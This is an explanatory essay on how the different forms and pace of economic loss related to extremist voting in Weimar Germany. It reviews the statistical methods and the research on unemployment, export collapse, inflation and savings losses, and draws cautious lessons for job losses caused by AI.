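# Economic loss and political extremism: how the form and speed of loss matter, from Weimar Germany to AI

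## The question, the Weimar record and how voting data can answer it

Economic hardship often but not always precedes gains for parties that reject democracy, and different kinds of hardship seem to have different effects. Scholars have looked hardest for an explanation in the Weimar Republic, the German democracy of 1919 to 1933, where a deep depression accompanied the rise of Adolf Hitler's Nazi party (NSDAP). According to *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler* (King, Rosen and colleagues, 2008), "Who voted for Hitler?" is the most studied question in the history of voting research.

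The question is newly relevant because of artificial intelligence (AI), which may cost people their jobs, reduce their pay or lower the standing of their trade. Governments have some influence over how fast this happens and who gets help. Weimar Germany went through a depression, not a technological transition, so its election returns can't be used to estimate the size of AI's political effects. The methods for separating one kind of loss from another apply to AI much better than the Weimar numbers do.

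### Four losses and their pace

An income loss is a fall in earnings caused by unemployment, shorter hours, lower wages or lower sales. A knife grinder whose factory cuts his week from six days to three has lost income, even though he still has a job.

Wealth destruction is a fall in net worth. In 1923, prices rose so far that a retired couple's savings of 10,000 marks would not buy a slice of bread. Net worth can also fall because debts grow in real terms. In a debt deflation, prices drop while the amounts owed stay the same, so a farmer who owes 5,000 marks must sell twice as much rye to repay the debt once the price of rye has halved.

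People can also lose state support through austerity, which means spending cuts and tax increases that aim to reduce a government deficit. A widow with no job and no debts can still be hurt if the state cuts her pension and closes her clinic. Status loss is a fall in a person's perceived social standing. A typesetter whose craft has been taken over by a machine may find warehouse work at the same wage and still feel that his standing has fallen. These categories can overlap. When the government cuts a civil servant's pay, for example, the income loss is also a form of austerity.

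Pace is the size of a loss divided by the time over which it arrives. If one family loses a third of its income within three months and another loses a third over fifteen years, the first family's loss is sixty times as fast. Pace does not measure how long people stay poor afterwards or whether they saw the loss coming. For example, a factory can close overnight on a date that everyone has known for two years. Governments can respond by cushioning, which replaces part of a loss through transfers, insurance, debt relief, services or new local investment. They can also use sequencing, which sets the order and timing of a change and the accompanying support.

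### Which votes count as extremist

An extremist party rejects liberal democracy itself. The Bundestag's history *Wahlen in der Weimarer Republik* calls both the Nazis and the German Communist party (KPD) extremist. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, because the nationalist DNVP, which formed a coalition with Hitler in 1933, also opposed the republic. *1933 Election Campaign*, from German History in Documents and Images, counts all three parties as hostile to it.

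Today's radical right is different, made up of nativist, anti-establishment parties that compete within democracy. Most modern studies measure votes for these parties, whose voters do not necessarily want elections to end. Radicalization here means a shift in vote share toward extremist or radical parties, not violence. *Financial crises and political radicalization* (Doerr, Gissler and colleagues, 2021) measures Nazi votes up to 1933 separately from attacks on synagogues in 1938 and deportations of Jews. The attacks and deportations took place under a dictatorship, and many people who had voted for the Nazis took no part in them.

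### Germany from 1923 to 1933

In January 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, an industrial region, to force Germany to pay its war reparations. The German government printed money to subsidize firms and workers there while they refused to cooperate, according to German History in Documents and Images. Inflation, already severe, ran out of control. A kilogram of rye bread in Berlin cost 163 marks on 3 January and 233 billion marks on 19 November, according to Historisches Lexikon Bayerns' *Inflation, 1914-1923*. People who lived on fixed incomes or were owed money lost most.

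The economy then recovered, and the years 1924 to 1928 became known as the "Golden Twenties". Output peaked in 1928, then declined gradually at first and more steeply later. With 1928 set at 100, employment was 99 in 1929, 92 in 1930, 80 in 1931 and 71 in 1932, according to *The Course of the Great Depression (1929-34)* from German History in Documents and Images. On the same scale, the cost of living fell from 102 in 1929 to 78 in 1933, which raised the real value of a debt in marks by about 30 percent.

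Registered unemployment in Germany rose 56 percent in a year, from 3,040,797 at the end of March 1930 to 4,743,931 at the end of March 1931 (Hansard, 1931). Estimates of the peak range from 5.6 million in 1932 to Doerr and colleagues' figure of six million, a third of the workforce, in 1933. Millions more kept their jobs but worked shorter hours for lower pay.

Heinrich Brüning of the Catholic Center party became chancellor in March 1930 and tried to balance the budget. *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2017) dates his first austerity plan to July 1930. He imposed it by emergency decree, and further decrees followed in June, October and December 1931. Together, the decrees raised nearly all the main national taxes, cut civil servants' pay and narrowed access to unemployment benefit. Danatbank, Germany's second-largest bank, failed in July 1931,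 setting off a run by depositors and a three-week closure of the banks. Brüning lost office at the end of May 1932. His successor, Franz von Papen, introduced modest job programs in the second half of the year, and President Hindenburg made Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933.

The vote shares below are percentages from the Bundestag's *Reichstagswahlergebnisse und Mandate in der Weimarer Republik*, except for the Nazi share in July 1932. That figure, 37.3 percent, comes from Galofré-Vilà and colleagues, while the Bundestag lists 37.4 percent.

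| National election | Nazi party | Communists | Turnout | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1924 | 6.5 (joint list) | 12.6 | 77.4 | Six months after the hyperinflation |
| December 1924 | 3.0 (Nazi-led substitute list) | 8.9 | 78.8 | Recovery under way |
| May 1928 | 2.6 | 10.6 | 75.6 | Output at its peak |
| September 1930 | 18.3 | 13.1 | 82.0 | Two months after the first decree |
| July 1932 | 37.3 | 14.6 | 84.1 | A year after the bank crisis |
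| November 1932 | 33.1 | 16.9 | 80.6 | Brüning gone, austerity easing |
| March 1933 | 43.9 | 12.3 | 88.7 | Hitler in office |

King and colleagues report only 31.1 percent for the Nazis in July 1932 because they divide by all eligible voters, not by votes cast. In November 1932 the Nazis lost 4.2 points but the Communists gained 2.3, so the two parties' combined share fell by only 1.9 points, and together they still held half the vote and a majority of seats. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues describe the March 1933 election as "tarnished by violence and intimidation". The Nazis' 43.9 percent in that election reflects fear as well as conviction, so a finding that rests on it alone deserves less weight.

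The Nazis' rise to 18.3 percent of the vote came ten months before the banks failed, so the bank crisis cannot explain it. But from then until July 1932 jobs, prices, benefits and banks all got worse together, and a single national series with seven elections cannot show which of these changed how people voted. A deep slump is also not enough by itself, since the United States had one of comparable severity and its voters did not turn to extremist parties on anything like this scale.

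### Comparing places

The slump hit some places much harder than others. Unemployment reached 28 percent in the port of Hamburg in 1932, but was about 5.8 percent in Münster, a city with many civil servants, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Unemployed Dock Workers in the Hamburg Harbor District (1931)*. Researchers use such differences to test, across hundreds of towns or districts, whether the Nazi vote rose more where a particular loss was larger.

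They usually begin with an exposure measure, a figure for how hard a national shock should hit a place, which they compute from the place's characteristics before the shock. Doerr and colleagues, for example, calculated what share of the assets of each city's joint-stock companies belonged to companies that banked with Danatbank in 1929. Where a shock has many parts, the usual form is the "shift-share" measure that Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2024), in *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments*, set out:

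$$z_i = \sum_k s_{ik}\, g_k$$

Here $s_{ik}$ is the share of town $i$'s workers who were in industry $k$ beforehand, and $g_k$ is the national change in that industry's employment. Suppose steel employment falls by 40 percent nationally and food employment by 10 percent. A town with half its workers in each industry has an exposure of 25 percent, while a town with a tenth in steel and the rest in food has an exposure of 13 percent.

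Towns differ in many other ways, religion above all: Protestants voted Nazi far more often than Catholics. Fixed effects deal with whatever stays constant. In a typical equation,

$$V_{ct} = \beta L_{ct} + \mu_c + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{ct}$$

$V_{ct}$ is the Nazi vote share in town $c$ at election $t$, $L_{ct}$ is the loss, $\mu_c$ and $\delta_t$ are separate constants for each town and each election, and $\varepsilon_{ct}$ is everything left over. The number of interest, $\beta$, is the change in the vote share that goes with one more unit of loss. If the Nazis rise from 5 to 15 percent in a Catholic town and from 20 to 35 percent in a Protestant one, the gap in the later election is 20 points, but 15 of those points were already there in the earlier one. With the constants, known as fixed effects, the researcher compares a gain of 10 points with a gain of 15 and relates the 5-point difference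 to the difference in losses.

Studies measure loss differently, with one using lost spending and another using ties to a bank, so researchers often restate $\beta$ in standard deviations (SD), the typical spread of a variable across places. If towns' vote gains have an SD of 7 points, an effect of 0.4 SD is 2.8 points.

Fixed effects do not help when something else changes at the same time. A city council may cut spending because local industry has collapsed, and the collapse, not the cut, may then drive voters away. An instrument can address this problem. It is a variable that shifts the loss and affects the vote only through that loss. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues used the share of each city's budget that came from national transfers in 1929. When Berlin cut transfers everywhere, cities that relied on them lost more, whatever the state of their own industry. If transfers fell by 25 percent,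 a city that drew 40 percent of its budget from them would lose 10 percent of its spending, while a city that drew 10 percent would lose 2.5 percent. The method fails if reliance on transfers was associated with something else that turned voters to the Nazis in those years.

Borusyak and colleagues distinguish two ways to justify a shift-share design. If there are many separate national shocks and they hit industries more or less at random, chance differences tend to cancel out. If there are only a few, the researcher must argue that places with high and low exposure would have followed the same path without the shock. The Weimar designs depend on this second argument, since one government cut the transfers and one bank stood at the center of the crisis, so it is especially important to check for earlier trends. Doerr and colleagues tested whether cities with ties to Danatbank had already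 been moving toward the Nazis in elections before July 1931, and found no sign of it. This makes a long-standing difference between the cities an unlikely explanation, but it cannot exclude another shock that hit the same cities in the same months.

### Votes of places and votes of people

Even a sound comparison of towns gives little direct evidence about who in those towns changed their vote. In an invented example, a district has 1,000 voters, all of whom vote in both elections.

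| | 1930 | 1932 |
|---|---|---|
| Voters with work | 900 | 700 |
| Unemployed voters | 100 | 300 |
| Nazi votes from those with work | 180 | 350 |
| Nazi votes from the unemployed | 0 | 0 |
| Nazi share | 18% | 35% |

Unemployment could triple in a district and the Nazi share of the vote nearly double between two elections without any unemployed person voting Nazi at either one. The unemployed might all vote Communist, while shopkeepers who have lost customers and clerks who fear losing their jobs switch to the Nazis. Concluding from the district's totals that the unemployed voted Nazi would be an ecological fallacy, an inference about individuals from figures about groups.

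The real data have the same gap. Weimar ballots were secret, so for each district King and colleagues had only the number of people in five occupational groups and the votes for six groups of parties (counting nonvoters as a group). From these 11 totals they had to estimate 30 unknown numbers. Arithmetic alone sets some limits, but they can be too wide to help much. In a district with 635 Nazi votes and 247 domestic employees, anywhere from none to all of those employees could have voted Nazi. The limits are tighter when a party is very strong. If 800 people in the invented district had voted Nazi in 1932, at least 100 of the 300 unemployed would have been among them. King and colleagues combined such limits with a statistical model that estimates where in the range the number falls, and they say the result cannot be definitive. Every figure for how unemployed Germans voted is an estimate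 of this sort.

Results about places are still useful despite the fallacy. If the Nazi vote rose most where jobs disappeared, that matters to a government deciding where to send help, even though it doesn't show whether the people who lost their jobs changed their votes or their neighbors did.

### Losses that hit everyone

Comparisons between places also leave out any effect that was the same across the whole country. Suppose the bank crisis raised the Nazi vote by 10 points everywhere, because it frightened even people who had never had an account at Danatbank, and by another 3 points in the cities that depended on the bank. Comparing cities would show only the 3-point effect. The other 10 points would be included in $\delta_t$, the constant for the election, along with the effects of everything else that happened nationally.

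Economists call this the missing intercept problem. Matthes, Nagasaka and Schwartzman (2025), in *Estimating the Missing Intercept*, illustrate it with American government spending. If a national increase raises spending more in Virginia than in Wisconsin, comparing the two states shows the effect of local spending, but not the effect of the increase on the whole country. Adding more states or towns does not help, because comparing places does not reveal an effect they all share. *When Does N Buy Precision?* (2026) makes the same point about large data sets.

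The national effect can be smaller than the local figure. In the model of Matthes and colleagues, this happens because higher government spending raises interest rates for everyone. Something similar could happen with votes. If people resent falling behind the next town, a loss that strikes all towns alike might change fewer votes than a comparison between towns suggests.

Comparing towns and districts can explain why the Nazi vote rose several points more in some places than in others, but it cannot show how much each cause contributed to the rise they all shared. That shared rise may well be the larger part of the 34.7 points the Nazis gained between 1928 and July 1932. King and colleagues point out that in most democracies, when a party gains some number of points nationally, nearly all districts and social groups shift by about that number, and they expected and found much the same in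 Weimar. Researchers would have the same difficulty separating causes if an AI shock reached every region of a country at once.

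## Losing a job or income

The Germans who turned most strongly to the Nazis seem to have been those who still had work but earned much less from it. The belief that the unemployed voted Hitler into power rests largely on the fact that unemployment and the Nazi vote rose together after 1928. Many people at the time took the first to be a cause of the second, as Falter (1986) recounts in *Unemployment and the Radicalisation of the German Electorate 1928–1933*, but the parallel rise does not show who cast the new Nazi votes. Most later researchers doubt that the unemployed went over to the Nazis in large numbers. Many of the unemployed voted Communist, which also counts as radicalization.

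### The dispute over unemployment

Frey and Weck (1981), in *Hat Arbeitslosigkeit den Aufstieg des Nationalsozialismus bewirkt?*, found that the Nazi vote rose with unemployment and concluded that Hitler could not have taken power without such a steep increase in joblessness. Stögbauer and Komlos (2004), in *Averting the Nazi Seizure of Power*, point out that Frey and Weck assumed unemployment affected voters in the same way all over Germany.

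The political scientist Jürgen Falter and three colleagues replied in the same journal in 1985. Their evidence, also correlational, suggested that the unemployed had not embraced the Nazis. Falter still thought that some workers had supported the party. In *The Economic Crisis of the 1930s and the Nazi Vote*, Falter and Zintl (1988) proposed that middle-class voters moved to the Nazis permanently, while workers who voted Nazi did so mainly in protest and could be won back. If so, middle-class voters should have moved only toward the Nazis, while workers should have moved both toward and away from them.

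Stögbauer (2001), in *The radicalisation of the German electorate*, reached a conclusion similar to Frey and Weck's using a different method. He followed 830 localities over time and related each party's vote share to the local unemployment rate, real income per head and the party's share at the previous election. On average, a 1 percent rise in the unemployment rate (from 10 to 10.1 percent, say) went with a 0.79 percent rise in the Nazi share, a 0.08 percent rise in the Communist share and a 1.28 percent fall in the governing parties' share.

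These estimates are weaker than the number of localities suggests, because each locality had only five elections between 1928 and 1933, from which Stögbauer had to estimate four coefficients per party. As Stögbauer and Komlos describe the equation, it also has no separate constant for each election, so the estimated effect of unemployment includes anything else that drew voters to the Nazis nationwide while unemployment was climbing. A town where unemployment doubled and the Nazi vote rose by exactly the national average would appear to show a strong effect. Stögbauer and Komlos relied on the same estimates when they simulated moving jobs between districts without raising total spending and concluded that a small shift could have denied the Nazis and Communists their joint majority in July 1932.

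The two sides disagree partly because they were answering different questions, so they could both be right. Falter wanted to know whether unemployed people voted Nazi. Stögbauer measured whether the Nazi vote in a place rose as it lost jobs, and he acknowledged that his data could not separate people who voted on their own economic situation from people who voted on the state of the economy.

### How the groups voted

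King and colleagues tried to estimate the votes of each group directly. They divided 681 districts into six sets, according to whether most people were Protestant and whether unemployment was below 10 percent, between 10 and 20 percent, or higher. Within each set they used the fact that a party's total must equal the sum of what it received from each group:

$$T_{ic} = \sum_r \beta_{irc}\, X_{ir}$$

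$T_{ic}$ is party $c$'s share of the voters in district $i$, $X_{ir}$ is the share of those voters who belong to group $r$, and $\beta_{irc}$ is the unknown fraction of that group who voted for the party. The method searches for fractions that are similar across the districts in a set and reproduce all the totals as closely as possible.

Researchers can estimate how each group voted from district results. Suppose, as a simplified example, that 10 percent of voters in one district are self-employed and the Nazis win 25 percent, while in another district 30 percent are self-employed and the Nazis win 41 percent. If each group votes the same way in both districts, 97 percent of the self-employed and 17 percent of everyone else must have voted Nazi. But if farmhands and clerks are also more likely to vote Nazi where more people are self-employed, the calculation wrongly assigns some of their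 votes to the self-employed.

King and colleagues explain the results through retrospective voting, the idea that people judge a government by its record because any challenger can make promises. This explains why voters leave the governing parties in a slump, but not which party they choose instead when there are many. King and colleagues argue that this choice depended on how the slump had affected the voters.

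The Communists directed their program at people who had lost their jobs or were likely to, and who needed work and benefits. The republic had introduced unemployment insurance in October 1927, which gave some of the unemployed a reason to stay with the Social Democrats, even though later governments cut it back severely. A shopkeeper couldn't be dismissed, but his takings might fall by half. Unemployment benefit was no use to him, and the Communists wanted to expropriate property like his, while the Nazis defended private property and promised to revive business. King and colleagues think that domestic employees, many of whom worked on farms, and people who helped in a relative's business saw things similarly. They seldom became unemployed, but they struggled to get by.

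King and colleagues call these groups the "working poor". The label is imprecise, because the census counted lawyers and a few large industrialists among the self-employed. The table gives each group's share of the people in their data and compares its Nazi vote with the 31.1 percent of all eligible voters who chose the party in July 1932.

| Group | Share of people (%) | Estimated Nazi support, July 1932 |
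|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 16.4 | Far above the national figure in most areas; about 91 percent in Protestant areas with high unemployment |
| Domestic employees and helping relatives | 19.7 | Above it in many Protestant areas; below it in Catholic areas with low or medium unemployment |
| Blue-collar workers with jobs | 31.4 | No higher than the national figure in Protestant areas |
| White-collar workers with jobs | 14.4 | No higher than the national figure in Protestant areas |
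| Unemployed | 18.1 | Below it in Protestant areas with high unemployment |

Unemployed people in Catholic areas turned mainly to the Communists, while those in Protestant areas split between the Communists and the Social Democrats. The working poor also voted differently by religion. Catholic domestic employees tended to stay with the Center party, which the Church and its local welfare network supported.

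The estimates also indicate which parties lost voters to the Nazis. About 45 percent of domestic employees and helping relatives supported the nationalist DNVP in 1924, but only 5 percent did by July 1932. Self-employed Nazi voters came largely from the liberal parties. King and colleagues separately estimated how people changed their votes between 1930 and July 1932. Between 71 and 87 percent of 1930 Communist voters, depending on the area, voted Communist again, and only 1 to 6 percent switched to the Nazis. About half of the Protestants who had not voted in 1930 or had chosen a small party voted Nazi in 1932. These figures do not show large numbers of workers moving back and forth between the Communists and the Nazis.

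The direction of these results is more believable than their size. A figure of 91 percent for any group in a free election is remarkable, and the method would produce such a figure if the neighbors of the self-employed also leaned toward the Nazis. In Catholic areas with high unemployment, the self-employed appear to have voted very strongly for the Social Democrats and the Center party, which directly contradicts the theory. King and colleagues could not explain this result and say that it may count against their theory or reflect the limits of their method. They also had to use occupation and unemployment data from the 1933 census for every election. The "unemployed" of 1930 in their data are therefore people who were out of work in 1933, many of whom must still have had jobs when they voted.

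### When exports collapsed

Brey and Facchini (2023), in *The consequences of a trade collapse*, studied foreign trade as a cause of job losses that came from outside Germany. They did not try to work out how groups voted. German exports fell by 67 percent between 1928 and 1932, a loss equal to 8.3 percent of the country's 1928 output.

Brey and Facchini calculated a shift-share measure of exposure for each of 785 counties, in marks of lost exports per inhabitant, based on the industries in which people worked in 1925. German exports might have fallen because German firms were already in trouble, so Brey and Facchini used American imports from Britain and France as an instrument. When Americans bought less French and German glass in the same years, the American slump is more likely to be the cause than anything happening in a Bavarian glass town.

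In a city with average exposure, the fall in exports reduced electricity use by about 16 percent and income tax revenue by about 9 percent, and raised the unemployment rate by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. If losing industrial jobs made people vote Nazi, the party should have gained most in the exposed cities.

The Nazi party gained less in counties that were more exposed to the fall in exports to the United States. An increase in exposure of one standard deviation, or 70 marks per inhabitant, was associated with a Nazi gain that was 1.8 percentage points smaller. The Nazi vote still rose almost everywhere, and the difference is small compared with the national rise of 34.7 points, but common belief would predict larger gains in the more exposed counties. In those counties, the Center party and various small parties, several of which represented the middle class, kept votes that the Nazis won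 elsewhere, and turnout fell. The Communists gained from the shock only in counties where they had previously been weak. Brey and Facchini found no similar pattern in the elections of 1920 to 1928, so the more exposed counties had probably not been more resistant to the Nazis before the shock. The estimate depends heavily on one industry, chemicals and pharmaceuticals, which accounted for a fifth of the fall in exports to the United States.

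The effect also depended on the type of job. An extra 10 marks per inhabitant of losses in white-collar work reduced the Nazi gain by 3.4 points, while the same loss in blue-collar work increased it by about 0.5 points, an effect barely distinguishable from zero. Brey and Facchini suggest that clerks disliked the party's proposals to cut unemployment benefits and put people to work at manual labour. Women in office jobs had a further reason to avoid the party, because the Nazis wanted them at home, and the white-collar effect was larger where more of the affected clerks were women. However, these estimates rely on each industry's national mix of occupations, so they compare counties whose industries employed many clerks with counties whose industries employed few, and cannot show how individual clerks voted.

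The loss then spread to the countryside. As people in industrial cities lost income, they spent less on food, and the prices of eggs, milk and potatoes fell further in the harder-hit cities. Bread prices hardly responded, because international markets set the price of wheat. The farmers who supplied these cities kept their farms and their work, at least for a time, but they earned less, and many were also heavily in debt. The Nazis did gain votes in these rural areas. Brey and Facchini estimate that a county's Nazi vote rose about 1.5 percentage points more if its nearest large city had lost an extra 100 marks of exports per inhabitant. It rose about 2.7 points less if the county itself had lost that much. The effect of the nearest city's loss turned from negative to positive once about 47 percent of a county's people lived in rural areas.

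In the later version of the paper, Brey and Facchini (2024) call this indirect effect, together with the party's farm policies, key to explaining the Nazis' success. A comparison of counties can't establish this, because most of the rise in the Nazi vote was common to all of them. But it does support King and colleagues' distinction between two kinds of income loss. Places where factory workers lost their jobs swung less to the Nazis than other places did, while the farm districts that lost those workers as customers swung more. The two studies use different data and methods, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone.

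It also helps to explain Stögbauer's finding. The slump was national, so unemployment and the Nazi vote could rise together in most localities even if the Nazis did worst among the people and in the industries that had lost the most jobs.

### Job loss since the 1990s

Modern studies more often find that job losses, or the threat of them, help the radical right. The closest study of layoffs themselves comes from Sweden, where employers must notify the public employment service before laying off five or more people. *Economic Distress and Support for Radical Right Parties* (Sirus Dehdari, 2022) compared these notices with local election results. Every 100 notices given to low-skilled workers born in Sweden were associated with 17 to 45 extra votes for the Sweden Democrats, a radical right party. That is a large effect, but some of the votes may have come from partners, neighbors or colleagues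 who received no notice.

Other researchers have studied competition from imports, which usually destroys jobs over years. *The Effect of Trade on Workers and Voters* (Dippel, Gold and colleagues, 2022) compares German regions by how much their industries competed with goods from low-wage countries between 1987 and 2009. Nationalist parties gained where imports grew and lost ground where exports grew, and changes in the local labor market explained much of the effect. The researchers also used a survey that questioned the same people year after year, which no one has for Weimar, and found that the political preferences of low-skilled factory workers responded most to trade.

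*Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) found that places in the United States more exposed to Chinese imports shifted toward Republican presidential candidates between 2000 and 2016. In elections to Congress, exposed areas with a white majority became more likely to elect a conservative Republican, while those where minorities formed the majority became more likely to elect a liberal Democrat. These shifts took place within and between two established parties, so they are evidence of polarization rather than of support for an extremist party.

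Industrial job loss held back the Nazis but has helped today's radical right. One possible reason is that a mass Communist party competed for unemployed workers' votes in 1932, and most rich countries now have no such party. Where radical parties exist on both sides, both can benefit. *Economic Deprivation and Radical Voting* (Dorn, Fuest and colleagues, 2020) found that economic deprivation in German counties between 1998 and 2017 raised the vote for both the radical left and the radical right. The Weimar results are therefore a poor guide to which party people will choose if AI takes their jobs.

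Job loss does not always radicalize a place. Cheap American grain reduced employment and total income in the Prussian countryside between 1870 and 1913, but Bräuer and Kersting, in *Trade shocks, labour markets and migration in the First Globalisation*, found no political polarization there. They attribute this to migration, because enough people left that income per head did not fall. In 1932 people had almost nowhere to go, and Brey and Facchini found that the cities with the largest export losses did not shrink relative to others. If AI eliminated the same office jobs in every city at once, moving would help as little as it would have in 1932.

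### Losing a job and fearing to lose one

The evidence from Weimar doesn't quite support the idea that fear of losing a job radicalizes people more than the loss itself. King and colleagues found that employed blue-collar workers, many of whom had good reason to fear dismissal, moved toward the Communists along with the unemployed. The groups that moved most toward the Nazis had the least reason to fear unemployment. Their earnings had already fallen, and no insurance scheme covered the loss.

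The role of fear is clearer in recent data. People who receive a layoff notice in Sweden have not yet lost their jobs and may never lose them, so Dehdari's main result combines anticipation with actual loss. He also used a survey that asked people how likely they thought they were to become unemployed. Low-skilled respondents who saw a greater risk were more likely to support the Sweden Democrats, while high-skilled respondents who saw a greater risk were less likely to. This is only a correlation, and people who already support the party may be more pessimistic about their prospects. Still, it suggests that the same fear can lead people with different skills to different parties, which matters for AI because many of the jobs it threatens belong to highly educated people.

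Unemployment figures alone would miss most of these voters, including the shopkeeper with fewer customers, the farmer whose prices have halved and the worker who has been warned but not yet dismissed. If an insurance company replaces half its clerks with software, the figures will include the clerks but not the café owner who used to sell them lunch.

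## Losing savings, and debts that outgrow income

Many farmers who kept their land through the slump also had mortgages, and a fall in income is much more dangerous to someone who owes money. A household's net worth is the value of what it owns minus what it owes. If a farm is worth 20,000 marks and its owner owes 10,000, his net worth is 10,000 marks. If land prices then fall by 30 percent, the farm is worth 14,000 marks, but he still owes 10,000. His net worth has dropped to 4,000 marks, a loss of 60 percent, compared with 30 percent for a neighbor with the same farm and no debt.

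Changes in the general price level also move wealth between lenders and borrowers, so severe inflation ruins lenders and severe deflation ruins borrowers. Suppose a retired teacher lent the farmer his 10,000 marks. If all prices double, he can repay her by selling half as much rye as before, and the money buys her only half as much. If all prices halve, he loses and she gains, though she may lose heavily too if he goes bankrupt.

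Germany experienced both the loss of savings and debts that outgrew incomes within ten years. *The Debt-Inflation Channel of the German (Hyper-)Inflation* (Brunnermeier, Correia and colleagues, 2024) shows how inflation wiped out debts. Prices rose thirtyfold between November 1918 and June 1922, so a debt fixed in marks at the start of that period had lost about 97 percent of its real value before hyperinflation began in July 1922. Bankruptcies fell as prices rose and stayed historically low even during the turmoil of 1923. Indebted companies gained at their lenders' expense. Among about 700 joint-stock companies, an initial debt ratio one standard deviation higher went with 7.5 percent higher employment during the inflation.

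### Hyperinflation and the Nazi vote

The Austrian writer Stefan Zweig believed that inflation, more than anything else, had made the Germans ready for Hitler. According to *Hyperinflation* (Barkhausen, 2025), many Germans still think so, although historians mostly blame the Depression.

The dates do not fit Zweig's view well. *Price levels and the Nazi vote* (Rauchway 2023) points out that a decade passed between the hyperinflation and Hitler's rise to power, with a severe deflation in between. Extremist parties did fairly well just after the hyperinflation. In May 1924 the Communists and the joint list that included the Nazis won a combined 19.1 percent of the vote, but by May 1928 the Communist and Nazi parties' combined share was only 13.2 percent. If the hyperinflation radicalized voters, much of the effect had worn off before the slump began.

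The inflation could still have made people more receptive to the Nazis when the next crisis came. Galofré-Vilà (2023) tested this in *Spoils of War* by comparing the cost of living in more than 500 cities with the results of the seven national elections from 1924 to 1933. He found no connection between local price rises and the Nazis' later success. He also read newspapers and pamphlets from the period. The Nazis campaigned against inflation, but from the autumn of 1931 the Social Democrats and Communists warned that a Nazi government would bring it back. People who feared another inflation therefore had reasons to vote against the Nazis as well as for them.

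Local inflation is a poor measure of lost savings. If prices rose a trillionfold in one city and 1.2 trillionfold in another, savings of 10,000 marks would be worthless in both. Losses would depend much more on how much people had saved in marks, and a town of pensioners and civil servants had more to lose than a town of factory workers. Comparing cities also leaves out the part of the shock that the whole country shared, which in this case could be most of it.

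German households in areas where inflation was higher in the 1920s still expect higher inflation today, according to research by Braggion and colleagues cited by Barkhausen. If living through worse inflation had also pushed people toward the Nazis, a comparison of 500 cities should have shown some sign of it. Galofré-Vilà's result is therefore fairly good evidence that the daily experience of rising prices did not produce Nazi voters, but much weaker evidence about the loss of savings.

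### What savers got back

A 1925 law restored part of the old claims. Mortgage lenders could generally recover 25 percent of the original value of their loans, and holders of industrial bonds 15 percent. A widow who had lent 10,000 marks on a house before the war might be owed 2,500. Most borrowers, however, could put off repaying the principal until 1932. Holders of government bonds did worse than these private lenders.

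Savers who thought this far too little founded the Volksrechtpartei ("People's Rights Party"). It won 1.6 percent of the vote in 1928, about half that in 1930, and almost nothing in July 1932. The Economic Party, which represented landlords and small businesses, fell from 4.5 percent in 1928 to 0.4 percent in July 1932. King and colleagues' estimates suggest that many voters for small parties switched to the Nazis in those years.

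The loss of savings may therefore have helped the Nazis indirectly, by driving some middle-class voters away from the older liberal and conservative parties years before the slump. This is hard to prove from election results. The savers' party was tiny compared with the Nazis' later gains, and a shopkeeper who left the Economic Party in 1932 had probably also lost customers in the slump, so the effects of the two losses are hard to separate.

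### Bondholders and wage earners in other countries

A better test of lost savings compares places by how much their people had invested, as *The ownership society and voting behaviour* (Hilt and Rahn, 2018) does for the United States. During the First World War, the government sold Liberty Bonds to tens of millions of households, most of which had never owned a financial asset other than a bank account. In late 1919 and early 1920, the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, raised its main interest rate from about 4 to 7 percent. New loans then paid more interest than the old bonds, so the price of the most widely held bond fell to about 85 percent of what buyers had paid.

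In the 1920 election, counties that had bought more bonds turned against the Democrats, who held the presidency. They voted against the Democrats again in 1924, after the bonds had recovered under a Republican president.

Counties that bought many bonds may have had other reasons to change parties, so Hilt and Rahn also used differences in bond sales caused by the 1918 influenza epidemic. Its deadliest wave spread from army training camps in October, during the fourth bond drive, and disrupted sales. Counties farther from the camps bought more bonds. Using predicted local influenza as an instrument, they estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in participation reduced the Democratic share of the presidential vote by an average of 3.3 percentage points between 1920 and 1932. The estimate would be wrong if distance from a camp affected votes in some other way. For example, counties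 far from the camps may have depended more on farming and suffered more when crop prices collapsed after the war.

These bondholders moved to the mainstream opposition. Hilt and Rahn estimate that without the bonds the Democrats would have won 12 more states in 1920 and still lost the election. The losses were also small by German standards. The bonds lost about 15 percent of their price and had recovered by 1924. The study shows that people will punish a government for losing them money, but not what these bondholders would have done if their savings had disappeared.

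Unexpected inflation has helped radical parties in recent decades. In *Inflation Surprises and Election Outcomes*, Federle, Mohr and Schularick (2024) studied how inflation surprises affected 365 elections in 18 advanced economies since 1948. The Kiel Institute's *Inflation shocks strengthen extremist and populist parties in elections* defines an inflation surprise as the difference between actual inflation and what people had expected a year earlier. A surprise of 10 percentage points increased the vote for extremist, anti-system and populist parties by 15 percent, which equals 1.7 percentage points according to an extract from the study in the German magazine Blätter.

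Surprise inflation hurts lenders more than expected inflation does, because lenders who see inflation coming can demand higher interest. But Federle and colleagues found that the effect was particularly strong when real wages fell, meaning pay did not keep up with prices, and less evident when wages kept up. Savers lose in both cases, so the difference suggests that people were reacting mainly to what their pay could buy.

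When growth was one percentage point higher than expected, the radical parties' share fell by about 0.25 points, according to a press release published by the German science news service idw. One point of unexpected inflation raised their share by about 0.17 points.

### The fear of another inflation

The hyperinflation may also have influenced the slump through its effect on policymakers. Galofré-Vilà finds it ironic that Chancellor Brüning, determined to avoid another inflation, drove Germany into deflation and austerity.

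Barkhausen examined 179 memoirs covering the early 1920s. Almost half mention the hyperinflation in only a few sentences or not at all, and about 70 percent do not discuss its causes. A few writers remembered 1923 as a cheerful time. Brüning was one of a small number who concluded that governments should tightly control spending and money. Memoir writers are not typical, and someone may suffer badly from a crisis without writing about its causes. Still, the memoirs suggest that some influential officials drew this lesson more firmly than the public did.

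Brüning's own fear cannot explain the whole policy. *Borchardt Hypothesis*, a reassessment of Germany's debt crisis, cites research dating deflationary policy from almost a year before he took office to nearly a year after he left. Other historians emphasize the danger of a foreign debt crisis, which would have limited any chancellor's choices.

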